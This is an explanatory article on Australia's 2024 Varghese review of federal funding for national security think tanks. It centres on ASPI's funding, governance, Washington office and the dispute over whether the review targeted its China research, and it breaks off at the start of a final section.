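# The Varghese review and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute

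## What was the Varghese review, and who commissioned it?

The Varghese review was a 2024 inquiry into what the Australian federal government (the Commonwealth) pays think tanks and universities for work on national security. Peter Varghese, a former head of the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, led the review and submitted his report that July. The government published the report with its response on 19 December 2024. In *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work*, Varghese (2024) counted 175 organisations that had received federal money over five years. One of them, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), attracted more comment than any other, and three of his 14 recommendations concern it alone.

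ASPI is a defence and security think tank in Canberra. John Howard's government set it up in 2001 because ministers wanted a source of defence advice other than the Department of Defence. *Cabinet’s gift of independence to ASPI* (2021), published on ASPI's own commentary site, The Strategist, describes the decision using cabinet papers. In 2000 the defence minister, John Moore, told cabinet that the government had almost no alternative analysis on matters such as the Collins class submarine project. Ministers considered seven possible structures, including a unit inside Defence and a university centre, and chose a wholly government-owned company. ASPI still has that legal form, known as a Commonwealth company. The Minister for Defence appoints its governing board, the ASPI Council, which includes a nominee of the Leader of the Opposition. According to ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025),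 its charter purposes are to offer government alternative advice on major strategic and defence questions, inform public debate and build expertise in the field. The charter, as quoted by Declassified Australia, also requires ASPI to "operate independently of Government and of the Defence Organisation".

Defence nonetheless pays for much of this scrutiny of itself. Cabinet expected the department to cover ASPI's whole budget, at $2 million to $3 million a year. By the start of 2021 Defence was paying $4 million a year but supplied only 35 per cent of the budget. Other federal agencies supplied 32 per cent, and the rest came from state and foreign governments, companies (including defence firms), universities and civil society. For many years ASPI produced one of the few detailed analyses of the defence budget outside government. It later became known for research on cyber security, critical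 technologies and foreign interference, and for using open sources to document China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Vinales and Greene (2024), in *Foreign policy think tank ASPI in the firing line*, described it to ABC readers as a think tank known for its critical stance on China.

### Who ordered the review, and who paid for it

Glyn Davis, then Secretary (the most senior official) of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, commissioned the Varghese review on 5 February 2024. He chose Varghese and received the finished report, and four officials from his department served as the secretariat. Some accounts call it a Defence review of ASPI, but Defence did not commission it and its scope was wider.

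Defence was also involved. The Parliament of Australia's *Public hearings* records that senators questioned Davis's department about the review on 12 February 2024. According to Greg Earl's account in the Lowy Institute's *Economic diplomacy* column, Lachlan Colquhoun, a deputy secretary, told the hearing that Defence had been considering a review of its own, and that the Prime Minister's department had widened the exercise because so many other agencies now funded such work. Colquhoun added that Defence would meet most of the cost. Varghese's mention of declaring his interests to Defence "as part of my contract negotiations" is consistent with that account, but he does not give the cost of the review or how the departments finally split it.

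The label is understandable because Defence had also provided half of the money under examination. Earl thought the funding arrangement might narrow the inquiry to hard security, but Varghese's definition of national security included energy security, climate security and irregular migration, and his data covered spending by 26 departments and agencies. Colquhoun played down the idea that the review aimed to cut costs but acknowledged that Varghese might find savings.

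### Varghese's background and interests

Varghese had spent 38 years in government service. He ran the foreign affairs department from 2012 to 2016 and had earlier been high commissioner to India and to Malaysia, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Peter Varghese AO*. He had also headed the Office of National Assessments, which was then the government's intelligence assessment agency. Since 2016 he had been Chancellor of the University of Queensland.

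Varghese's career had left him with ties to most of the bodies he was reviewing. He chaired the advisory council of Asialink, which had received $250,695 in the period, was a Distinguished Fellow of the Australia India Institute, and sat on the international advisory council of the Asia Society. He had been a fellow of the Perth USAsia Centre, and in 2017 he had reviewed both that centre and the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. He had advised the National Security College, a training and research centre at the Australian National University, and had spoken at events or written for several think tanks, including ASPI. He declared all this to the Prime Minister's department before accepting the job. In his view, the connections helped him understand the sector and did not improperly influence his recommendations.

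He points out that he made no observations about Asialink. He did write that recent Defence funding for the Australia India Institute's work on national security was welcome and should continue. The remark is a single sentence and the institute is not among the largest recipients, but he was praising a body of which he was a fellow.

His university post matters more, because universities compete with ASPI for this money. Peter Jennings, a former executive director of ASPI, made this point to PS News (2025), noting that the University of Queensland had received just over $1 billion in federal funding in 2023. Michael Shoebridge, who also used to work at ASPI, was milder in *PM's secret think tank review* (2024), calling Varghese in many ways a logical choice, though one who would have to put aside any favour towards universities. Varghese later recommended that money ASPI had received without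 competition go to an open tender in which universities could bid. That gives some weight to the concern about his university post, but it is not evidence that the post influenced his advice.

### The terms of reference

The terms of reference cover payments by national security agencies to outside organisations for informing public debate, contributing expertise to policy or strengthening partnerships. They don't name any think tank. The core group was the departments and agencies on the Secretaries' Committee on National Security, whose members are department and agency heads and which advises the government on national security. Varghese was to judge current performance over no more than five years, though he could look further back at how officials had made the original funding decisions. He used the period from 1 January 2019 to 31 December 2023 and included any agreement active during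 that time, even if it began earlier or ended later.

Varghese counted research, events and professional development as "strategic policy work". He left out technical research and operational activities, such as training for foreign partners.

Davis wanted three things from him:

- a stocktake of what each agency funded and each recipient did, with the objectives, funding model and governance of each activity;
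- an evaluation of how well those activities performed, on measures such as impact, value for money and probity;
- recommendations for improvement.

For the second task, Varghese offered what he called high-level observations on the organisations that had received more than $5 million, and declined to write a detailed report card on each recipient. He discussed ASPI at the greatest length, partly because of the volume of comment and partly because the government, as its owner, can change its governance directly.

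### Meetings and submissions

Most of the evidence came from private meetings. Varghese lists 43 organisations and 26 individuals he consulted directly. They include Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the defence and foreign ministers, the then Leader of the Opposition, Peter Dutton, and the then ambassador in Washington, Kevin Rudd. The list also includes ASPI and Strategic Analysis Australia, the small think tank where Jennings and Shoebridge now work.

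There were also 20 written submissions. Besides ASPI and several other funded bodies, the authors included:

- John Howard, the prime minister who founded ASPI;
- Senator James Paterson, the opposition's home affairs spokesman;
- the US House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party;
- Lieutenant General Stephen Sklenka, deputy commander of US Indo-Pacific Command.

A foreign legislature's committee and a serving foreign general wrote to the review, which is unusual for an Australian inquiry into grants. Varghese describes the submissions as very positive about ASPI and suspects that ASPI encouraged many of them. In the meetings, he writes, "a more nuanced picture emerged". Outsiders cannot easily check this difference, because the secretariat had promised to keep submissions confidential and Varghese rarely says who told him what in the meetings.

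### Where the money went

The stocktake is the most reliable part of the review. Over the five years the government spent about $199 million, or roughly $40 million a year, through 622 agreements. Defence provided about $100 million, the foreign affairs department $36 million and the Office of National Intelligence $19 million.

Varghese divides the money into two kinds. Operating funding pays running costs, such as salaries, rent and utilities. Fee-for-service funding buys something specific, such as a report, a conference or a course. Only four of the 622 agreements provided operating funding, yet they made up 28 per cent of the money. The other 618 were worth between $750 and just over $10 million each.

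The difference matters for independence. Shoebridge argues that officials prefer to fund individual projects because a think tank that needs the next commission has a reason to please them. He says ASPI's multi-year grant let it do longer-term work that made ministers uncomfortable. Varghese agrees that short contracts keep researchers looking for money. He also found that no organisation had competed for its operating funding, and people he consulted regularly complained of favouritism.

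| Recipient, 2019 to 2023 | Operating funding ($m) | Fee-for-service funding ($m) | Total ($m) | Share of all funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian National University | 7.3 | 41.5 | 48.8 | 25% |
| ASPI | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 19% |
| American Australian Association and its two centres | 15.3 | 2.0 | 17.3 | 9% |
| RAND Australia | 0 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 7% |
| Lowy Institute | 0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 7% |
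| Australian American Leadership Dialogue | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 4% |
| All other recipients | 0 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 31% |

These figures come from the data attachment to Varghese's report, and the shares are calculated from his totals. The American Australian Association is a private body that passes federal money on to the United States Studies Centre and the Perth USAsia Centre, so the table combines the three.

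The figure for the largest recipients is $127 million in the report's main text and $138 million in the attachment, because the main text counts only the Australian National University's National Security College, while the attachment counts the whole university. ASPI's figure is the same in both, and it ranks lower either way. The university as a whole received far more than ASPI, but the college alone received $38.0 million, only half a million dollars more than ASPI.

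ASPI received 45 per cent of all the operating money and about 9 per cent of the fee-for-service money. Its $25 million operating agreement was the largest of the 622 agreements. That sum matches five years of Defence's $4 million annual payment plus the $5 million that Defence added in May 2021 for an office in Washington. Any change to the rules for operating funding would therefore affect ASPI more than any other recipient, whatever the motive for it.

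### From commission to publication

Davis's department wanted the report by the middle of 2024, and Varghese was nearly on time. His covering letter to Davis is dated 26 July, and the report's cover is dated 31 July. The government then held the report back for almost five months. Some delay was expected because the terms of reference required the report to go first to Davis and the Secretaries' Committee, then to Cabinet or one of its committees. Earl noted in February that the department had not said at the outset whether it would publish the report at all.

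On 12 November Shoebridge complained that outsiders could not tell whether Varghese had even made recommendations, and that the submissions were also secret. He thought this an odd way to handle a review about informed public debate. Without this information, rumours spread. *Labor review raises coercion fears for national security research and think tanks*, a press report that Senator James Paterson later reposted on his website, described months of talk about cuts to ASPI's budget and speculation that the government wanted to curb the institute's criticism of Beijing.

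The government released the report and its response together on 19 December 2024. It accepted eight of the 14 recommendations in full and three in principle, and noted the other three, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Release of the report and government response*.

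## What did the review say about ASPI, and what did the government accept?

Varghese concluded that the system for funding national security research was "not broken" but had considerable room for improvement. He wrote that Australian officials make strategic policy largely among themselves and tend to treat outside experts as stakeholders to manage. He wanted more contestability, meaning that independent analysts and rival proposals should test government policy before ministers settle on a course. It seemed to him that ministers were keener on this than officials, who thought outsiders lacked full information, especially intelligence.

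Varghese rated the sector's performance as mixed. The people he consulted generally valued its events and training courses, though some found the courses too expensive. Research received the largest share of the money and drew more complaints. Varghese found high-quality, data-driven work in too few places, and he thought some organisations strayed from analysis into opinion. Some people told him they could predict an organisation's position on an issue before reading its research. Expertise was also uneven, with many experts on the US alliance and far fewer on China, India, Japan, Indonesia or Korea. By his account, Australia's 40 universities together produce no more than five honours graduates a year in Chinese studies with Chinese language.

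Varghese's verdict on research rests mostly on interviews and his own judgement. He did not grade a sample of reports or publish any measure of quality. His criticism of the funding is better supported because it draws on the stocktake of agreements. The government had no common objectives or priorities for the sector, and officials explained what they wanted case by case. Non-competitive grants made up 29 per cent of the money, including all the operating funding. Among the competitive programs, Defence's Strategic Policy Grants Program, one of the main sources of project money, funded only about one application in 15 in 2023 and one in six in 2024.

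### ASPI's record and "op-ed overreach"

Varghese had no doubt that ASPI had produced some ground-breaking analysis. His earliest example is a June 2003 report on Solomon Islands, which he called the widely recognised intellectual precursor to the Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands, an Australian-led intervention to restore order there. He also praised ASPI's work on the defence budget, cyber security and foreign interference. He wrote that its research on China's treatment of the Uyghurs "rightly attracted international attention" and was a textbook use of open sources. He mentioned that critics found some of these reports overly ideological, but did not endorse that criticism.

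The main complaint Varghese heard concerned what he called "op-ed overreach" by ASPI's previous executive director, whom he does not name. Peter Jennings held the post from 2012 to 2022. Varghese accepted that Jennings had a right to offer opinions, but objected that many of the columns expressed personal views without deep ASPI research behind them, and that too many became partisan or even attacked individuals. ASPI was never meant to have an institutional view separate from its researchers' conclusions. Varghese judged that the columns made the public doubt that ASPI still followed this principle, and that its reputation suffered.

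Outsiders cannot easily test this charge because Varghese cites no particular column, gives no count and includes no reply from Jennings. Jennings had written in 2021 that ASPI "can't afford to be partisan", which The Canberra Times quoted when he left. He and Varghese evidently agreed that ASPI should not be partisan, but the remark does not settle whether his columns met that standard.

Varghese also blamed the ASPI Council. He thought it should have seen the damage and brought ASPI back into line with its non-partisan charter, though he did not want it to vet research conclusions. He therefore called the episode a failure of governance as well as of individual judgement. He argued that the Defence Minister should no longer choose every Council member.

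That last step is the weakest part of his argument. He offers no evidence that the members failed to act because a minister had appointed them. He also reports that the current director, Justin Bassi, and the Council's chair were already recalibrating ASPI's approach, and they were doing so under the old appointment system. There are good reasons to spread appointments more widely, but the op-ed episode does not show that the old system caused the problem.

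Another weakness in oversight was that ASPI, which held the largest operating agreement, had gone 17 years without a full evaluation, since 2007. The United States Studies Centre and the Perth USAsia Centre had each been evaluated four times, most recently in 2022, and the National Security College three times since 2010. Varghese credited such reviews with clear improvements at other centres. His own chapter on ASPI was not a substitute for one, because he did not assess what ASPI delivered for its money.

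### The recommendations and the replies

In its response of 19 December 2024, the Australian Government (2024) agreed to recommendations 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 9, 13 and 14. It agreed in principle to 8, 10 and 11, and noted 3, 4 and 12. Seven of the 14 recommendations matter most to ASPI.

| Recommendation | Varghese's reason | Government's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2. The Secretaries' Committee on National Security approves annual priorities for the sector | Government did not know, or did not tell researchers, what it wanted | Agreed, but ministers will settle the priorities |
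| 3. ASPI and three other centres keep their funding until 30 June 2027 | An abrupt end in mid-2025 would be too disruptive | Noted, with agreement in principle to extensions, subject to the budget and spending rules |
| 4. Operating funding moves to five-year cycles from 2027–28, with an evaluation in year three and an open tender in year four | Competition would reduce favouritism and complacency | Noted, with agreement in principle to five-year cycles "where appropriate", possibly starting earlier |
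| 10. Bodies that receive operating funding adopt better governance and admit a government observer to their boards | An observer could explain government priorities and see how the body uses public money | Agreed in principle, with observer status as a minimum |
| 11. ASPI gets a new Council of up to eight, which appoints the executive director | ASPI would be more independent and less partisan | Agreed in principle, with changes to the appointments |
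| 12. Government supports deductible gift recipient status for ASPI | Tax-deductible gifts would help ASPI raise money | Noted; ASPI may apply through the usual process |
| 13. Federal funding for ASPI's Washington office ends after 2024–25 | The Australian Government should speak to Washington with one voice | Agreed |

The government's labels are a poor guide to how much it accepted. It "noted" recommendations 3 and 4, but it supported the main idea of each without making a firm commitment. ASPI's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) accordingly said that the government had agreed in principle to extend ASPI's Defence grant for two years. The government left more open in its reply to recommendation 4. It expected evaluations, but did not commit to holding them in year three or to an open tender in year four. Varghese had also wanted the Secretaries' Committee to draw on his review when it made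 decisions for the first cycle, so his criticism of ASPI could have counted in a later funding contest. The government did not address that proposal.

The government said it agreed with recommendation 2 but changed who approves the priorities. Varghese wanted department and agency heads to approve them after their deputies had consulted the sector. The government gave the decision to ministers and did not mention consultation in its explanation. Capital Brief's *Labor wants permanent say on ASPI board appointments* reported that the Secretaries' Committee would set the priorities, which was Varghese's plan rather than the government's.

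The change matters because Varghese also wanted recipients of operating funding to focus most of their ordinary work on those priorities. He left them some freedom to explore new issues and insisted that funders have no influence over conclusions. Even so, ministers would choose many of the subjects on which ASPI is supposed to offer them alternative advice.

Of the recommendations the government "noted", it came closest to refusing Recommendation 12, which concerned deductible gift recipient status for ASPI. This status lets donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. Other think tanks commonly have it, but ASPI's legal form as a Commonwealth company had appeared to rule it out. Varghese wanted the government to back an application, if necessary by naming ASPI in the tax law, provided the minister approved guidelines making clear that donors were not buying access to government. The government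 told ASPI to apply like anyone else and offered only to consider a special listing if that failed. In the same response, it encouraged think tanks to find other sources of money.

Varghese saw no compelling reason to change ASPI's legal form, despite the extra auditing and paperwork it brings. He also did not think government ownership should excuse ASPI from competing for funds.

A board observer attends meetings but takes no part in decisions. The National Security College and the two US-focused centres already had government observers, and Varghese reported that most organisations with them found the arrangement useful. Bassi called it "clear interference". A non-voting official could still make a board more cautious about work that criticises the government. But ASPI has had closer ties to government than an observer would create. SourceWatch's *Australian Strategic Policy Institute*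 reports that ASPI's website once said the secretaries of Defence and Foreign Affairs should be full Council members. A Defence official also sat on ASPI's audit and risk committee in 2024–25.

The other recommendations concern the whole system. Varghese proposed common principles for funding decisions (1). Departments would still be free to commission their own work (5), through a single office in each department where practical (7). He also wanted security clearances for more outside experts (8) and more staff exchanges (9). The government accepted these, though it agreed to the clearances only in principle. It also agreed to a central database of agreements (6), but pointed to existing public registers and left departments to find the most efficient method.

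In Recommendation 14, Varghese said any further grant to the Australian American Leadership Dialogue, which runs private talks between the two countries' leaders, should depend on matching money from the US government and a substantial private contribution. He also outlined ways to raise the sector's funding from $40 million to $50 million a year, though he did not consider an increase urgent. The government declined to spend more for now.

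### The Washington office

ASPI opened its Washington office in July 2022 with the $5 million that Defence had added to its grant. Supporters told Varghese that visiting ministers and senior officials needed an Australian venue for speeches and roundtables. He replied that these visitors had managed perfectly well for decades with prestigious American think tanks as hosts.

Varghese was more troubled by the office's formal task of influencing US policy debates. He asked which debates ASPI would try to influence and what policy it would promote. An independent institute may disagree with the government that owns it, and Americans could mistake its views for official ones. He thought the task belonged to the government, especially the embassy. In his view, ASPI could keep the office with private money but should not claim a government mandate. The government accepted this reasoning and agreed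 to stop funding the office.

Bassi defended the office to Capital Brief, arguing that American think tanks are full of people who have recently served in government or may soon return to it, and that Australia would need such contacts during Donald Trump's second administration. His argument has some force, because an American host can give a visiting minister a platform for a day but does not give Australia its own analysts in the city. An overseas office can also serve one of ASPI's founding objectives, which is to promote international understanding of Australia's strategic and defence policy perspectives.

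Bassi went too far in suggesting that Varghese entirely dismissed "track two" engagement, or dialogues between people outside government. Varghese regretted the falling support for such talks in Asia and thought the Leadership Dialogue's personal networks would benefit Australia for decades. He objected instead to a government-funded institute trying to steer US policy.

On that narrower point Varghese has the better argument. But he did not assess what the office had achieved or consider whether Defence could keep funding it for research and dialogue alone. Such a limit would have answered his concern about mixed messages, though he might still have thought the office poor value.

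### Who would choose the Council and the director

When Varghese reviewed ASPI, the Defence Minister appointed the whole Council, including nominees of the Prime Minister and the Leader of the Opposition. ASPI's *Corporate Plan 2025–26* (2026) still described this arrangement. The Australian Government's directory entry, *Australian Strategic Policy Institute Limited (Board)*, gives the Council's maximum size as 12.

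| | Old arrangement | Varghese's proposal | Government's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Defence Minister | Appoints the chair and all members | Appoints the chair and two members | Nominates the chair and two members |
| Prime Minister | Has a nominee | Has no nominee | Has no nominee |
| Leader of the Opposition | Has a nominee | Appoints two members | Nominates two members |
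| Council itself | Appoints nobody | Appoints up to three members | Nominates up to three members |

The minister would choose three of the eight members of a full Council, but three of the five in place before the Council selects the rest. If the Council decides by simple majority, those three could select the members who are supposed to bring a non-political perspective. Varghese's safeguard is a skills matrix, a list of the expertise a board needs, which would limit whom they could select but still leave them a choice. The eight places also include no obvious seat for the executive director, who sat on the old Council, and neither Varghese nor the government explains whether the director would stay on it.

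Capital Brief correctly presented the plan as a way for Labor to keep a say over ASPI even out of office, but the rule applies to whichever party is in opposition. In December 2024 that was the Coalition, which therefore stood to benefit first, with two choices instead of one.

The government also changed how members would be appointed. Varghese wanted the minister, the Leader of the Opposition and the Council each to appoint their own members. In the government's version they "nominate" members, and the appointments then go through the processes in the Cabinet Handbook, the government's guide to Cabinet business. The government did not say who would make the final decision. It would probably keep that power itself, and could in principle reject the opposition's or the Council's choices. This considerably weakens the reform, which was meant to take appointments out of the minister's hands.

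Varghese and the government also differ over the appointment of the executive director. Varghese wrote that the power to appoint should rest with the Council "and not the Minister for Defence", which implies that the minister held it. The government promised that the Council would appoint the director "in consultation with the Minister for Defence", and described this as consistent with ASPI's existing constitution. The two accounts cannot both be fully right, and neither quotes the relevant clause. The Department of Defence's *Schedule of documents* (2022) lists an eight-page copy of the constitution among papers that officials released in full under freedom of information law.

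Those papers concern Bassi's own appointment and give a better idea of how the power worked in practice. The Council had found Bassi suitable but told the government it preferred someone else, according to briefing notes quoted in HR Career's *Dutton's pick uncovered*. Peter Dutton, then defence minister, "agreed to nominate" Bassi, who had been chief of staff to the foreign minister, Marise Payne. In *Appointment of a new Executive Director of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute*, Dutton (2022) cited Bassi's national security experience and wide networks. Labor's defence spokesman, Brendan O'Connor, complained that the government had "disregarded" ASPI's recommendation.

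The Department of Defence's *FOI 440/21/22 Statement of Reasons under the Freedom of Information Act* (2022) shows that the 29 documents about the selection included material prepared for Cabinet.

The word "nominate" may reconcile the two accounts. The Council may have held the formal power to appoint while the minister decided whose name went forward. If so, consultation could range from a courtesy call to a repeat of 2022, whereas Varghese's wording would have left the choice to the Council. The question became practical in August 2026, when the Council began looking for Bassi's successor (Defence Connect, *ASPI begins search for fifth executive director after Bassi departure*).

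## Was the review aimed at ASPI's China and technology work?

Varghese's text does not support the claim that he set out to punish ASPI for its work on China. He praised that work, rejected the idea of cutting ASPI's funds because of it, and wanted more Australian research on China. The motives of the people who commissioned him are harder to know. Some critics argued that, whatever the motive, the changes would give any government more ways to steer think tanks, and that Beijing would see them as a win.

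### The "Kill ASPI" charge

Some people suspected that the review was aimed at ASPI before its report came out. In June 2024, *China-hawk think tank fears cuts* (Knott, 2024) quoted an anonymous source in the Defence community who kept hearing that the review was "an anti-ASPI thing". The Prime Minister's department told Knott that it was not aimed at any one organisation. At an ASPI conference that week, someone asked the defence minister, Richard Marles, whether the government valued frank outside advice. "Fearless advice is always welcome," he said, and then joked that this was probably how he would sidestep the question.

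Peter Jennings (2024) made the accusation most bluntly, the day after the review was published. In *Varghese review will kill off fair, open policy debate*, he wrote that people in Canberra knew the exercise as the "Kill ASPI" review and that ASPI's crime was to have annoyed Labor ministers, partly by exposing Chinese attempts at covert influence. His evidence from the review is paragraph 107, where Varghese calls it dangerous to think of shutting down a think tank because the government dislikes its analysis. Jennings inferred that the idea of a shutdown must have come from whoever commissioned the review.

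The preceding paragraph, 106, suggests otherwise. In it, Varghese says "some in the media" have the idea that he might withdraw ASPI's funding because it had criticised government policy or "is seen as anti-China", and that he does not share it. Jennings leaves that sentence out. Varghese's denial of a press rumour does not reveal what he was instructed to do.

Jennings was also the target of the report's main criticism of ASPI, "op-ed overreach". He replied "better overreach than underreach" and fairly pointed out that Varghese gave no specifics. His stake in the matter makes him a poor judge of Varghese's motives, though he could still be right. He was also careless with at least one recommendation. He warned that the proposed central database would constrain how think tanks raise money outside government, but Varghese had proposed a record of the government's own agreements.

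On the day of publication, Senator James Paterson and the defence spokesman, Andrew Hastie, both from the Coalition, then in opposition, issued a joint statement, *Varghese review recklessly undermines our national interest* (2024). They said the recommendations would leave ASPI "neutered" and argued that competitive tenders would let Labor coerce think tanks into following its line on China. Paterson told Mcilory and Connors, in *Labor accused of payback against think tank for its criticism of China* (2024), that Labor wanted to bring ASPI "to heel". The reporters wrote that even people who agreed with the recommendations widely saw the review as politically motivated, but they did not name any of these people. In Capital Brief's view, the number of recommendations specific to ASPI had strengthened that impression.

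There is decent evidence that Labor disliked ASPI. Vinales and Greene reported growing unease in Labor circles about executive director Justin Bassi, who had created a senior position for a former Liberal Party colleague and published research highly critical of Labor policies. Ministers had also bristled at an ASPI report, published just before Knott's article, that accused them of raising defence spending too slowly. AAP's *Australia risks falling behind without defence reform* reports that in May 2025, after another critical ASPI report on the defence budget, Anthony Albanese said the institute needed to "have a look at themselves". The Nightly's *Anthony Albanese's flippant dismissal of defence warning weakens Australia* reports that he called the report predictable and said people from former governments ran ASPI.

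These complaints are far more about party ties and defence spending than research on China, and the two reports that provoked ministers came out after the review had begun. The complaints make it plausible that some in government hoped Varghese would be hard on ASPI, but neither Jennings nor the Coalition produced a document or named witness showing that anyone asked him to be.

Varghese's treatment of another think tank, China Matters, also counts against the charge. Linda Jakobson, a China specialist, set it up in 2014 to improve Australian policy towards China, and at its peak it was a tenth of ASPI's size. The previous Coalition government stopped funding it and, according to Laurenceson's *Mega-thinktanks have one dangerous thing in common* (2024), revoked its deductible gift recipient status. Simons, in *Red flags* (2024), called it highly credible and saw its undermining as a sign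 of geopolitical naivety among Australia's leaders. Bassi has said the decision was not ideological and that the think tank's research varied in quality. Varghese called the decision "so regrettable" in the same paragraph where he said Jennings's columns were not a sufficient reason to cut ASPI's money. He was applying the same rule to China Matters, which the Coalition had dropped, as to ASPI, which Labor disliked.

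The episode is awkward for the Coalition, which in 2024 was warning about governments that punish think tanks over China. It also helps Bassi's side more than he might like, because an Australian government had ended a think tank's grant, its defenders could call that a judgement about quality, and outsiders could not easily prove otherwise.

### Would the changes give government too much control?

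Bassi set out his objections in *Varghese review will undermine think tank independence* (2024), published on 24 December on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist. He called some recommendations reasonable. But he thought Varghese's support for independence was rhetoric, and that tenders, official research priorities, government observers and "co-design" of projects would all undermine independence.

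He thought some think tanks would censor themselves if they had to tender for funding, and asked readers to imagine two institutes bidding for one grant when one of them had been nicer to the government. The risk is real, but ASPI's existing block grant also depended on a minister's goodwill. Other think tanks told Mcilory and Connors that such funding was an unfair advantage and rare internationally. The grant supplied 28 per cent of ASPI's revenue in the 2023 financial year, and other federal money supplied a further 29.2 per cent.

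A tender can't be more independent than the people who choose the winner. Varghese wanted the competition to inform decisions by the Secretaries' Committee on National Security, whose members run Defence and the other departments whose advice ASPI exists to contest. Bassi could have given this point more weight.

His argument about priorities is stronger. He wrote that if ministers choose the topics, research on the Chinese military's rapid modernisation might not go ahead when it did not suit them. ASPI had already told the review that departments tend to avoid paying for research on sensitive subjects, especially China, and should have incentives to fund it. Varghese conceded part of this in an interview with James Curran, a historian at the University of Sydney. Curran's column, first published in the Australian Financial Review and reprinted by Pearls and Irritations as *Marching blindfolded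 into the new Cold War*, reports that Varghese accepted a government could manipulate the priorities to hear only what it wanted, but trusted public servants to pick the big questions on which they needed outside views.

That answer fits his own plan, in which department heads approve the list, but not the government's version, which gives the decision to ministers. Bassi was right to object to the change. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has since issued guidance that the priorities are not meant to be criteria for funding, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

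The recommendation for board observers drew the angriest reactions but probably matters less. The Greens senator David Shoebridge (not Michael Shoebridge, the former ASPI analyst) told Vinales and Greene that no self-respecting independent think tank would accept an observer. The National Security College and the two US-focused centres already had one, usually a department secretary. Varghese thought a less senior official would do, and wanted observers kept out of decisions. He told Ison (2024), in *'Kill ASPI' review triggers backlash*, that he had recommended only observer status, not membership, and insisted that none of his recommendations compromised independence.

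Bassi wrote that an official in the room "likely has impact", including by discouraging criticism, but he gave no example from the three centres. Varghese's evidence is not much better, because he relied on what people at funded organisations told him, and they had reason to be polite about an arrangement with their funder. ASPI also differs from those organisations because it was founded to challenge Defence, and an observer from Defence would hear its board discuss work about Defence.

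Bassi was correct that the government had gone further than Varghese on this point, since it called observer status appropriate "at a minimum". The government explained the phrase by noting that some officials already held fuller positions on such boards, but the wording still allowed for more than a silent observer.

Paterson called the observers "Orwellian", but said in the same interview that the government already appointed ASPI's Council and that this was the appropriate way to direct its strategy. This is a strange defence of independence, because a minister who picks every voting member has far more power than an official who cannot vote. The review proposed to reduce the minister's power and to give the Leader of the Opposition a second seat. In December 2024 that leader was Peter Dutton, who had chosen Bassi. A government that wanted only to make ASPI compliant would hardly have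 made him that offer, even if it kept some control over the final appointments. Paterson and Hastie's statement does not mention the offer.

Bassi compared co-design to a bureaucrat telling actors how to stage *Hamlet*. Varghese meant that officials and researchers should agree on a project's scope and adjust its direction together as it went along, though funders would have no say over the conclusions. Agreeing on the scope is normal for a report that a department has ordered. Adjusting the direction halfway through is riskier, because by then officials may have seen where the findings are heading.

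Marcus Hellyer, who works with Jennings at Strategic Analysis Australia, had a different complaint. Hellyer (2025), in *The Varghese review*, declined to say whether this was a "get ASPI" review. He doubted that senior officials would ever welcome outside challenge, however the government arranged it. A 2014 review of Defence had made contestability one of its first principles, and Defence set up an internal team to provide it. Hellyer ran the part of the team that examined maritime projects. Defence shut the team out of the competition for its future submarine, although the staff had security clearances, and never told him why.

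Hellyer thought that if officials would not listen to their own security-cleared colleagues, giving them more supervision of ASPI was unlikely to make them listen to it. He also thought Varghese was inconsistent about opinion. Hellyer had worked for Varghese at the Office of National Assessments, and recalled that much of what the agency sent to ministers was also largely opinion.

Hellyer concluded that the review was "mostly harmless" because it was largely irrelevant, which is hard to reconcile with his colleague's talk of slow strangulation. His submarine example concerns only one department and one very large purchase, but it bears on the weakest part of Varghese's scheme, its dependence on officials wanting to hear from critics. The problem was still unresolved in October 2026, when the podcast host Darren Lim discussed it with two guests in *What are think tanks for?* Lim asked whether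 more contestability could be reconciled with more government direction of research, using ASPI and China Matters as test cases.

### The 14 grievances and the signal to Beijing

In 2020, Chinese embassy officials in Canberra gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances. One was that the federal government funded an "anti-China think tank", which the list accused of "spreading untrue reports, peddling lies around Xinjiang and so-called China infiltration" (Packham 2024, *'Don't hand China think tank win', warns James Paterson*). The entry does not name ASPI, but James Paterson said there could be little doubt that it meant ASPI, and the institute's critics read it the same way. In April 2024 Paterson wrote to Varghese that cutting ASPI's funds would look like a "capitulation" and would frighten other researchers away from subjects that displeased Beijing.

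The review then made 14 recommendations. Bassi wrote in The Strategist that the number held "a grim irony" for China watchers. He acknowledged that Beijing "hasn't quite got its way", but suggested that embassy officials might have celebrated after comparing the two lists.

In his column, Curran accused Bassi of equating the two lists and called the comparison "not only reprehensible, but juvenile". Replying for ASPI, its analyst Euan Graham (2025) said in *ASPI is and will remain independent* that Bassi had simply noted a numerical coincidence. Neither description is quite accurate. Bassi did not equate the lists, since he said Beijing had fallen short. But he did more than note a coincidence, because he plainly meant the champagne line to make readers think the review had pleased the embassy. The shared number means nothing in itself, as most of the 14 recommendations deal with matters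 such as databases, secondments and grant administration, which have no counterpart in the complaint about ASPI.

Graham was more persuasive on timing. The government published the review in the same week that it celebrated the full return of the live lobster trade with China, which Beijing had restricted. He argued that, whatever anyone intended, Beijing might conclude that Australia had curbed ASPI to improve relations and that economic coercion worked. He thought the timing showed poor judgement at the least. ASPI's Washington director made a similar point to PS News about the office losing its funding. John Anderson, who was deputy prime minister when ASPI began and had sat on its Council since 2022, said both Beijing and Washington would see a capitulation, and threatened to resign.

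None of them cited a Chinese reaction to the review, so the claim is a guess about how Beijing would see it. The principle is also flawed, because if every cut to a body that Beijing dislikes counts as capitulation, the embassy's hostility would guarantee that body's funding. James Laurenceson, who directs the Australia-China Relations Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, had already called Paterson's warning "nonsense", because an embassy official's complaint should have no bearing on how Australia spends public money. Graham's argument more sensibly supports a narrower conclusion, that a government with good reasons to change ASPI's funding should state them clearly and time the change carefully. This government did neither especially well.

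### What ASPI's critics wanted

Several Australian academics disliked ASPI's China research for reasons worth considering, though Bassi wrote that it was controversial only in the sense that Beijing didn't like it.

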